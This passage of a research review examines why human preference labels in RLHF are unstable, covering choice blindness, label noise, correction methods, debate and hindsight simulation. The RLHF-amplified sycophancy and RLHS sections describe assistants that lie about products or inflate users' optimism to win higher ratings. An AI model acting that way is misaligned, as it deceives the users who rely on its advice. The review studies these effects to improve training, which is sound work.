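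By this measure, a careful annotator could look inconsistent. Someone who rates a question about how schools store grades as harmless and a request for a named child's records as very harmful has a wider range of privacy scores than someone who rates everything about privacy as moderately harmful. The more "consistent" half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the other half may have removed noise, or people who were more lenient or drew finer distinctions.

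Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators, a realistic number for labelling. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

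### Changing what annotators believe

People may also change their labels because they have learned something about the system they are training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help train a simulated self-driving car. Participants compared 15 pairs of short videos. Both videos in a pair showed the car driving legally along the same route, but in one it drove faster and left less room for error.

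Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well and overtake safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video. The analysis included 46 people in each group and was limited to answers they were extremely confident about.

People who had seen the car crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen it drive well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the car crash would favour caution more strongly roughly two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

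This need not be a bias. A sensible teacher might recommend a shortcut along the edge of a cliff to a skilled driver but not to a beginner. Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, but moved at random half the time. The agent did somewhat better when it learned from labels that accounted for its random moves than from labels that assumed perfect control.

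An annotator who starts to prefer cautious driving after seeing the car crash may still care about the same things as before. She wants passengers to arrive quickly and safely, and has learned that this car is unsafe at high speed. A developer who kept only her labels might conclude that she now values speed less. That conclusion would be wrong if the car later improved.

### Changing the question and the screen

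In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's labels but not their goals. They taught participants a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short sections of different routes.

We can reasonably compare these sections by how many points the vehicle has collected so far, or by how close its decisions were to the best possible play. A vehicle that stops for a coin may have more points than one that heads straight for the destination, even though the second may have made better decisions that haven't been rewarded yet.

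In the first experiment, which had about 40 people in each group, the researchers displayed one of these two measures next to each route without telling people to use it. For both measures, people's choices followed the displayed measure more closely than the choices of people who saw only the routes. Training people to use one of the measures also worked, though with only ten people in each group. When the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a different game, only the training in counting points still had a significant effect. They suspect the other method was too tiring to apply in an unfamiliar game.

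The last experiments changed only the question. Each group of nine people saw one of three versions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards counting points. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge the paths that way. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither new question significantly moved choices in the intended direction, and one significantly moved them towards a measure the researchers had not been aiming for.

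The samples were small, and the game is very different from a conversation with a chatbot. But unlike in real labelling, everyone knew the scoring rules, and the rules never changed. The displays and the training changed people's labels even though the goal stayed the same. A developer who took the labels as direct evidence of what people wanted from the vehicle would reach different conclusions depending on which screen the labellers had seen.

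Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that if people can compare answers in several reasonable ways, developers can choose the one their reward model assumes and design the labelling screen and annotator training to encourage it. This could make labels more consistent without making anyone's values more settled. It also makes repeat rates harder to interpret, because annotators who have learned a rule may repeat their answers only while they keep applying it.

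The belief and interface experiments compared different groups of people, so they don't show whether someone whose answer changes under a new wording would change it back under the old one. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same person the original question again.

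## What unstable labels do to a reward model

More labels help cancel out annotators' mistakes if the mistakes are equally likely to favour either answer. If most of the mistakes favour the same answer, extra labels can make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose answer B would win a share p of its comparisons with answer A if nobody made a slip, but annotators record the opposite of what they meant a share e of the time. B's wins then come from annotators who meant B and recorded it correctly, plus annotators who meant A and slipped:

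observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, B wins 74% of the labels instead of 90%. The fitted score gap falls from 2.20 to about 1.05, but B still ranks above A. Such errors pull the win rate towards 50%, and push it past 50% only if annotators slip more than half the time.

More labels make the order clearer but don't restore the gap, which settles at about 1.05. Large gaps also shrink proportionally more than small ones. With a 20% error rate, a gap of 0.41 shrinks to 59% of its size, and a gap of 2.20 shrinks to 48%. No measured gap can exceed 1.39, because even an answer that everyone prefers loses 20% of its comparisons.

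The Bradley-Terry formula allows for some labels that contradict the ranking. If p, the probability that B is preferred to A, is 0.9, then 10% of labels favour A even when nobody makes a mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of variation by drawing 300,000 labels from the formula. Of these, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. The results followed the same trend as before, though a little less closely. The theory behind the trend implies that more comparisons are needed for it to appear when labels are noisy.

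### One-sided errors can reverse the order

In the business plan example, suppose 60% of annotators would choose the warning, B, on reflection, but a quarter of them pick the warm answer, A, in the moment. The other 40% choose A either way. B then wins 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks A first. The labels differ from what the annotators would choose on reflection in 15% of cases, a smaller share than in the example of random errors.

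The table shows how often A would win a majority if 60% of annotators favour B on reflection and each label comes from a different annotator.

| Errors | B's expected share | Chance that A wins most of 100 labels | Chance that A wins most of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Random, 20% of labels | 56% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| One-sided, 15% of labels | 45% | 82% | 99.9% |

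Working conditions might cause one-sided errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under sustained strain may favour answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. If that answer would otherwise have won 50% of its comparisons, it now wins 53%, and the reward model scores it 0.12 higher than the alternative. With a penalty strength β of 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the trained language model will write the comforting one 3.3 times as often as the other. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured this effect in RLHF labelling.

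There is better evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who found this tendency in existing preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a systematic bias of this kind skews the best-fitting scores even with unlimited data. The skew comes only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them.

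Consistent errors sometimes do less damage than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that systematic shifts in the labels barely changed a reward model's benchmark results, while making 25% of the labels random lowered its average score from 0.843 to 0.804. An annotator who exaggerates every preference, for example, makes a consistent error but still ranks the answers correctly. Consistent errors can change the ranking when they favour a feature that only one answer has, such as warmth.

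### Swapping people's choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) argues that RLHF wrongly assumes that annotators' preferences reflect stable internal states. The argument starts from choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In the original 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

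Wu adapted this experiment to labelling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected. For half of the comparisons, they then explained their choice on a page that showed only one answer. For four of these, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Of the 50 people, 39 missed all four.

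One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's link with the "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

Most explanations weren't like this. Wu used language models to classify all 200, then checked the results. Of the explanations, 34.5% fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, although they hadn't objected to the swap. Another 21% fitted the substituted answer, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either.

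Wu also tested whether AI judges would do better. Wu had fifteen language models each choose between two answers, then sent a message calmly thanking them for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. When the message instead identified the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. All fifteen are older than the best models of late 2026, so current judges may behave differently. Developers can avoid the problem by recording the first choice and then ending the conversation.

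### What a missed swap shows

Wu's participants had already chosen when the swap happened. In ordinary labelling, the platform would have recorded the label by then, and showing the wrong answer on a later page wouldn't change it. The 91% shows that people often forget their choices, fail to monitor them, or don't report what they notice, but it isn't an error rate for labels. Someone can have a good reason for choosing an unfamiliar answer and forget moments later which one it was.

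The explanations suggest that many participants did have reasons. In 111 of the unreported swaps, the explanation was specific enough to match to an answer, and 62% of these explanations matched the original choice.

People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs while a camera measured their pupils. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened after unreported swaps, which suggests surprise. Some participants said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

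A second experiment, with black-and-white photographs of faces, gave weaker results. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, perhaps because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. In both experiments, people were less likely to report a swap when they had been unsure of their choice. The rates for photographs may not apply to AI answers, but nine of Wu's participants objected to none of the swaps and then described them afterwards.

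Wu replies that silent noticing makes no practical difference, because a platform records labels, not pupil sizes. This reply would matter if the platform showed annotators the wrong choice and asked them to confirm it, but ordinary labelling has no such step.

If swaps changed people's later choices, that would be stronger evidence that preferences are constructed. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier findings that, immediately after a swap, people liked the rejected option more. Grassi and colleagues think people who were nearly indifferent may have knowingly changed their minds, or their memories of the options may have faded.

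Wu would have to show people the same pairs again to learn whether their original choices were arbitrary, and lists this as future work. The small retest of personalised answers, in which people repeated 68% of their choices, is more relevant to that question than the missed swaps are.

### Reward models trained on reversed labels

In the last experiments, Wu directly measured the effect of wrong labels, whatever their cause. Wu randomly reversed up to half of the labels on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and fitted two kinds of reward model to them, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu then measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in 8,552 unaltered test pairs. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, while the larger model required 33%.

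Accuracy changed much less. The share of test pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic, because random errors shrink the gap between two scores before they change the order. If a reward model fitted every pair perfectly, reversing 25% of labels would halve the gap for near ties, and reversing 19% would halve it for pairs with a 90% win rate. A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every score has the same effect on the ideal language model as doubling β, and the developer could compensate by halving β.

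Changes in the order are more serious, and they too can be missed if we look only at accuracy. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy, since about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

"Right" here only means that the model agrees with the test label. Wu notes that the researchers who built the dataset agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the same dataset, and all of them scored below 0.74 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With labels this hard to predict, a small fall in accuracy is weak evidence of how many rankings have changed.

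Errors on close pairs did far more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the largest score gaps, the signal stayed largely intact, and the smaller model ranked 23% of the test pairs differently. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal and raised that figure to 40%. This is worrying because people are least consistent when two answers are close. However, Wu reversed every label in the close group, whereas an annotator who can't decide would pick each answer about half the time, so the experiment probably overstates the harm from ordinary indecision.

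Wu also used the reward models to select answers, in a procedure called best-of-N. A language model writes N answers to a request, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests and used the reward model trained on the original labels to judge the selected answers. Selection with uncorrupted scores improved the judged quality by 0.335. The improvement shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and at 50% selection did no better than picking at random.

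The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The gradual decline before that is more informative, although the judge was another reward model, not a person. Wu also warns that the corrupted models' scores rose as N grew, which gave an illusion of progress. But random scores would also rise, since the highest of 64 can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

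Best-of-N doesn't train the language model, so unstable labels could do more harm in full RLHF, which does. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) cites a finding that a 10% increase in reversed labels can reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, the developer can undo their effect. Solving the earlier formula for p gives

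p = (observed win rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

so an observed rate of 74% with 20% errors becomes (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 90%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same idea to direct preference optimisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives their loss as

corrected loss = [ (1 − e) × loss(recorded label) − e × loss(reversed label) ] / (1 − 2e)

If the error rate e is right, the average corrected loss over many labels equals the average ordinary loss on labels with no errors. Individual labels can still be wrong, so the method needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. To keep the same bound as with error-free labels, a developer would need 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%, while no number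 would be enough at 50%.

The labels alone don't determine e. For a single pair, an observed win rate of 74% could come from a true rate of 90% with 20% errors, 80% with 10% errors, or 74% with none. The *Guide* suggests that e is usually between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program that flags suspicious labels and estimated error rates from 1.4% to 47.8% across five public datasets, including 39% for HH-RLHF. But an automatic check can't reliably distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference.

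Applying the correction to one-sided errors can make the estimate worse. In the business plan example, 15% of the labels are wrong and B wins 45% of comparisons. If the developer sets e to 0.15, the formula gives B a corrected share of 43%, which is further from the 60% who would choose it on reflection. The correction fails even though the overall error rate is right, because the formula only works when errors are equally likely in both directions.

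*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found a similar problem in an experiment that reversed labels to favour shorter answers. With 20% or more of the labels reversed, a method that explicitly modelled noise did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation. The paper's own method, which doesn't model the noise, did better.

Some methods don't require the developer to know e. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual loss with one where the loss for a label and the loss for its opposite always add up to the same number. The paper proves that random errors below 50% then leave the best-fitting ranking unchanged. This result can also cover a bias towards the answer on the left, because shuffling the positions turns that bias into random error. Shuffling can't do the same for a bias towards warm answers,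 because an answer's warmth doesn't depend on its position.

Xu and colleagues let the error rate differ from pair to pair. They estimate it from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the model's current scores for the two answers. If the estimated rate for a pair exceeds 50%, training favours the answer the annotator rejected. This could correct errors on long, difficult pairs. But the method assumes that the annotator already has a true preference and that errors occur when something else, such as distraction, reverses the label. If an annotator has a good but unusual reason for her choice, the method might treat it as an error.

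### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Developers can also estimate a separate error rate for each annotator. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe an established method called Crowd-BT, which in slightly different notation calculates

P(annotator picks A over B) = q σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q) σ(r_B − r_A)

Here q is the annotator's reliability. This is the formula for random errors again, with e = 1 − q. An annotator with a q of 1 follows the shared scores, one with a q of 0.5 picks at random, and one with a q of 0 reverses the scores.

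Crowd-BT needs some questions with known answers to make its first estimates of workers' reliability. Shejole and colleagues developed a method that estimates reliability and scores together from the comparisons alone. They tested it on 250,249 judgments about which of two photographed people was older. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores put 79.0% of pairs in the right order, and the new method put 79.2% in the right order. The dataset's creators had already removed many careless workers, which may explain the tiny gain. When Shejole and colleagues added enough simulated spammers to make up 44% of the workers, the ordinary scores got much worse, while the new method remained among the best.

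These models are therefore most useful when many annotators click at random or try to sabotage the results, and less useful against a shared bias. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) points out that Crowd-BT can't detect biased annotators and treats them as random. The paper proposes modelling the influence of features that the developer already knows to be irrelevant, such as an answer's position on the screen. This is easy to justify for position, but a developer who classes warmth as irrelevant has already decided that people shouldn't value it.

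Age also has a correct answer, which many labelling questions don't. Without known answers, an annotator looks reliable if her choices fit scores that mostly reflect everyone else's choices. If nine annotators pick the warm comments on business plans and a tenth keeps picking the warnings because she has checked the figures, the model will give her a low reliability.

A single reliability score can also misrepresent someone who has changed her mind. Suppose an annotator picks the warm answer for 50 plans, realises that users could lose their savings, and picks the warning for the next 50. If the shared scores consistently rank one kind of answer higher, half of her labels will contradict them. Crowd-BT would estimate a q near 0.5 and give her labels little weight, although she followed a clear rule in each half.

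## How judgments change after reflection, argument or seeing the outcome

An annotator who prefers warm comments on 50 business plans and warnings on the next 50 may have changed their mind after thinking the question over, hearing an argument, or learning what happened to the first users. Researchers have tried to produce each kind of change in experiments. Few of them used the comparisons that developers collect, but their results give some idea of how readily people change their answers and why.

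### Seeing that two choices conflict

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described changing his mind about a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The puzzle has two pairs of gambles, and a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides what each gamble pays.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
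| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune. Gambles 3 and 4 will probably pay nothing, so gamble 4's slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize looks attractive. Then he laid the gambles out by ticket. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 3 is identical to gamble 1, and gamble 4 is identical to gamble 2. His choices therefore broke the independence axiom. Although he had learned no new fact, he switched to gamble 3 and kept his preference for gamble 1. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes the passage in which he wrote that he had "corrected an error".

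Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, and early evidence supported him. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people written arguments about their choices in puzzles like this one and let them choose again, but few changed their answers. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sample was small and the gambles were imaginary, but that newer experiments with modern methods support the result.

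Nielsen and Rehbeck got a different result by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. They used pictures of coloured circles to explain six rules, including transitivity and independence, to 110 people, mostly students. For each rule, people could have the rule applied to a later choice or make that choice themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each rule. Everyone then chose between gambles picked to provoke violations, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

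People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. They were least willing to change their choices for rules that involve mixing gambles. They changed their choices in 34% of conflicts over independence, the rule Savage had broken, and left 47% unresolved.

One of the six rules forbids response instability by requiring that someone who picks p over q once always pick p over q. In 52 conflicts with this rule, people changed their choices to fit it 79% of the time, and nobody dropped the rule. An annotator who learned that she had picked A once and B once would therefore probably want to settle on one of them. The rule doesn't determine which, and Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design the experiment to show whether people tend to keep their first answer or their second.

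People might also change their answers just because an experimenter has shown them a rule. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. For example, one said that anyone who prefers p to q and q to r must prefer r to p. Only about one person in ten accepted these opposite rules. When the choices of those who did conflicted with such a rule, they dropped the rule 35% of the time and changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time.

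This check was less reassuring in a shorter online experiment with 500 people, which focused on independence and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with each rule, good or bad. Changing a choice to fit a rule is therefore not always a sign of careful thought. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to drop it, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either.

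Fatigue seems to have had the opposite effect, making people keep their old answers. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a version that charged people a dollar to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to resolve, and the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that this design made the rules look too attractive, so they left out the deliberately bad rules and displayed the gambles so that people could see a reason to break a good one. In one pair, both gambles had a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first had a 62% chance of paying at least €9 and the second only 58%. Under a rule called dominance, the first is therefore better. The display also showed that, for one set of numbers, the first gamble would pay nothing and the second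 would pay €30. Someone who wants to avoid regretting that outcome might deliberately choose the second.

The 237 people in the main analysis could review all their choices, including those that broke no rule. With four rules per person, there were 948 cases. In 240 of these, the person broke the rule and ended with a clear position on it. In 167 cases they stood by their choices and rejected the rule, and in 73 they corrected their choices and accepted it. By this count, about 70% of these violations were intentional.

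The two studies' results differ partly because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only if they had accepted the rule, which leaves out anyone who had thought about it and rejected it. Herweg and colleagues include those people, but their method also counts someone as breaking a rule intentionally if she never accepted it and clicked through the last stage without thinking.

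In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked people about the same retirement investments in different ways, then pointed out where their answers were inconsistent, without teaching them any rule. According to Herweg and colleagues, people on average revised their answers towards the independence axiom. This method is the easiest of these to adapt to labelling, since a developer could show an annotator two conflicting labels she gave and ask which one she stands by.

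### Talking through what matters

The rules in these experiments came from economists. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), people tried to work out their own rules by talking with a language model, using a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA).

In the first task, 21 people watched a character gather apples and rubbish on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. They judged whether it behaved respectfully. After they had commented on a few examples, the language model listed the features they seemed to be using and suggested others. Anyone whose view had changed could go back to the examples once. Everyone then answered a question about a case that was hard for the model to classify, and labelled 50 scenarios.

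The system used the whole conversation to predict each person's labels. Its accuracy, with respectful and disrespectful scenarios weighted equally, was 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In the second task, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. With so few people, the true gain could be between 4 and 27 percentage points.

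Ordinary labels worked better on the crash task. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels predicted 79% of the rest. Labelling all 50 scenarios took people about 12 minutes, compared with about 18 for the dialogue. On the first task, where people used more varied criteria, the same kind of network predicted only 59%.

The dialogue may have helped people explain their existing views without changing them. Only seven of the 21 people in the first task went back to the examples, and one of the nine in the second. In interviews, several said their idea of respect had started as something simple, such as staying in one's own orchard, and become more nuanced, while others said they had used the same rules throughout. Nobody labelled the scenarios before the dialogue, so it is unclear whether their labels changed.

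Because people gave these labels after talking to the language model, some of IRDA's advantage over the other system could come from influencing the answers it then had to predict. Suppose the language model suggested that a respectful character would pick up rubbish before apples, and the person adopted the idea. Their later labels would reflect it, but only the system that had the conversation as input could predict this in advance. Blair and colleagues regard such influence as part of helping people construct their preferences, and it may often be welcome. But a system that suggested worse ideas could gain accuracy in the same way.

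### Hearing both sides

Debate is a proposed method for helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on questions about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

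The study analysed 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the main condition, people chose an answer, read three short turns from each debater, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In another condition, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which might be wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but they became more confident.

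Part of the gain from debate could have come from guessing again. The debate group started below 50%, so if they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, we would expect their accuracy to rise by almost nine points. Guessing would not have raised the accuracy of the group with a single adviser. The two groups' final scores also differ by only nine points, which could easily happen by chance with 80 or 90 people in each. The result is still encouraging, because people who saw the debate changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

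Combining people's separate judgments after a debate improved accuracy further. Majority votes in groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Discussing the debate with others did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62%.

Discussion sometimes made the answers of AI judges worse. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and instructed some copies to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, judges in a correct minority changed their answers 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those in a wrong minority. Forcing the panels of three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

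Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, with judges in a wrong minority changing their judgments more often than those in a correct one. The judges' instructions also included different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Because the instructions told judges what to believe, some changes may reflect how the models resolved conflicting instructions.

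Every question in this study had a correct answer, so the study is evidence that people can correct their beliefs, not that they changed their values. Corrected beliefs can change comparisons even when values stay the same. But if the debate is about how much encouragement a nervous beginner deserves, researchers have no correct answer to check people's judgments against. They could count how many people changed sides, but the side that gained more might just have had the better debater.

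### Finding out how the advice turned out

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess what will come of it, and the advice itself influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to remove this influence by showing the evaluator a simulated outcome first. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating depend on

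immediate value = average benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average benefit, given facts that the conversation cannot change

When users rate an assistant's advice before seeing the outcome, the assistant can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. It can raise a rating given after a simulated outcome only by helping the user make a better decision. The simulation may be wrong, but exaggerating won't raise the rating as long as the assistant's words don't affect the simulated facts.

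In the main experiment, the assistant helps a customer choose between three products whose features only the assistant can see. The customer's benefit is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy something without the feature they need. If the product has that feature, the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three models on sale has it. One assistant falsely says that the cheapest one does. The customer buys it, expecting a benefit of 1, and gets −1. A second assistant admits that none of them has it, so the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If we ask the customer to compare the assistants straight after the conversations, the first wins by 1 to 0. Once the television arrives, the second wins by 0 to −1. The preference label reverses, although the customer wanted the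 same thing throughout.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. Another language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was better. When it judged the conversations immediately, training raised satisfaction but reduced the real benefit, which fell below zero in the shopping task. When it saw the simulated outcomes first, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Models trained on these later judgments, for the shopping task alone, also did better on general tests of truthfulness.

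People supplied none of those training labels, but 200 people tried the finished shopping assistants. Each person needed a product that met a requirement and used an assistant trained in one of the two ways. They rated the assistant out of five, and those who had bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

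| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate judgments | Assistant trained on judgments after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely showed that one assistant was much worse. For the assistant trained on immediate judgments, these ratings did not correlate significantly with how much people benefited. A developer who repeated the first question many times would have learned little more, because people didn't yet have the information that later changed their ratings.

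As in the debate study, people corrected a belief. The researchers had told them to get 8K resolution, and they learned only whether they had got it. Someone who lives with an expensive television for a year might discover that 8K makes no difference to her, which would change what she wants from the next one. This experiment couldn't detect that kind of change.

Simulated outcomes would be harder to use for the business plan. An annotator who reads that the user launched the business and lost their savings will probably favour the warning, but she may favour the praise if she reads that the user already knew about the losses and gave up for lack of encouragement. Averaging over many simulated users would keep the label from depending on one unlucky story, but someone would still have to choose how likely each story is and how far into the future it runs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge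 that longer chains of events will need more adaptable simulations.

### Telling revision from persuasion or fatigue

People may change their answer because they heard a good reason, because a speaker was persuasive, or because they want to finish work. We can check whether the change lasts, whether it extends to similar cases, and whether the person still endorses it after learning what caused it. For the business-plan annotator, we could show her the same pair next week, then show her another loss-making plan. We could also tell her about anything that may have influenced her, such as the batch of accounting errors she had just finished, and ask whether she still stands by her new answer.

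If someone who chose A earlier switches to B because she is tired, she will probably go back to A after a rest. But a change can last even if it didn't come from reasoning, since a good advertisement can influence people for years.

Similar cases are more informative if they include one where the reason doesn't apply, such as a user who already knows about the losses. An annotator who has only learned to pick the gloomier answer will pick it in that case too.

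Telling people what changed their judgment can expose influences they would reject, such as a clumsier version of option B that made B look good by comparison. However, people may say they endorse a change out of politeness, or to avoid going through the question again.

The studies covered only parts of these tests.

| Study | Does the change last? | Does it extend to similar cases? | Do people endorse it knowing the cause? |
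|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck | Not tested | Not tested on new gambles after the revision | Partly: people saw the rule and the conflict before deciding |
| Herweg and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested on new gambles after the revision | Partly: people reviewed the rule and all their related choices together |
| Blair and colleagues | Not tested | Unclear: people labelled new scenarios, but only after the dialogue | Partly: some people described the system's influence in interviews |
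| Carro and colleagues | Not tested | Tested, with an inconclusive result | Not tested |
| Liang and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested for people's ratings | Partly: buyers knew what they had learned and could return the product |

None of the five asked people again days later. The kidney study did follow people for up to two weeks, but it didn't record the reasons for their choices.

Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a debate extended to new questions by asking some people a different question on the same topic afterwards. For example, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. The second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%, so it may be no better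 than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people did about as well on the new question as others did on the one they had seen debated. But the difference between those two groups is also uncertain by about 14 points in either direction.

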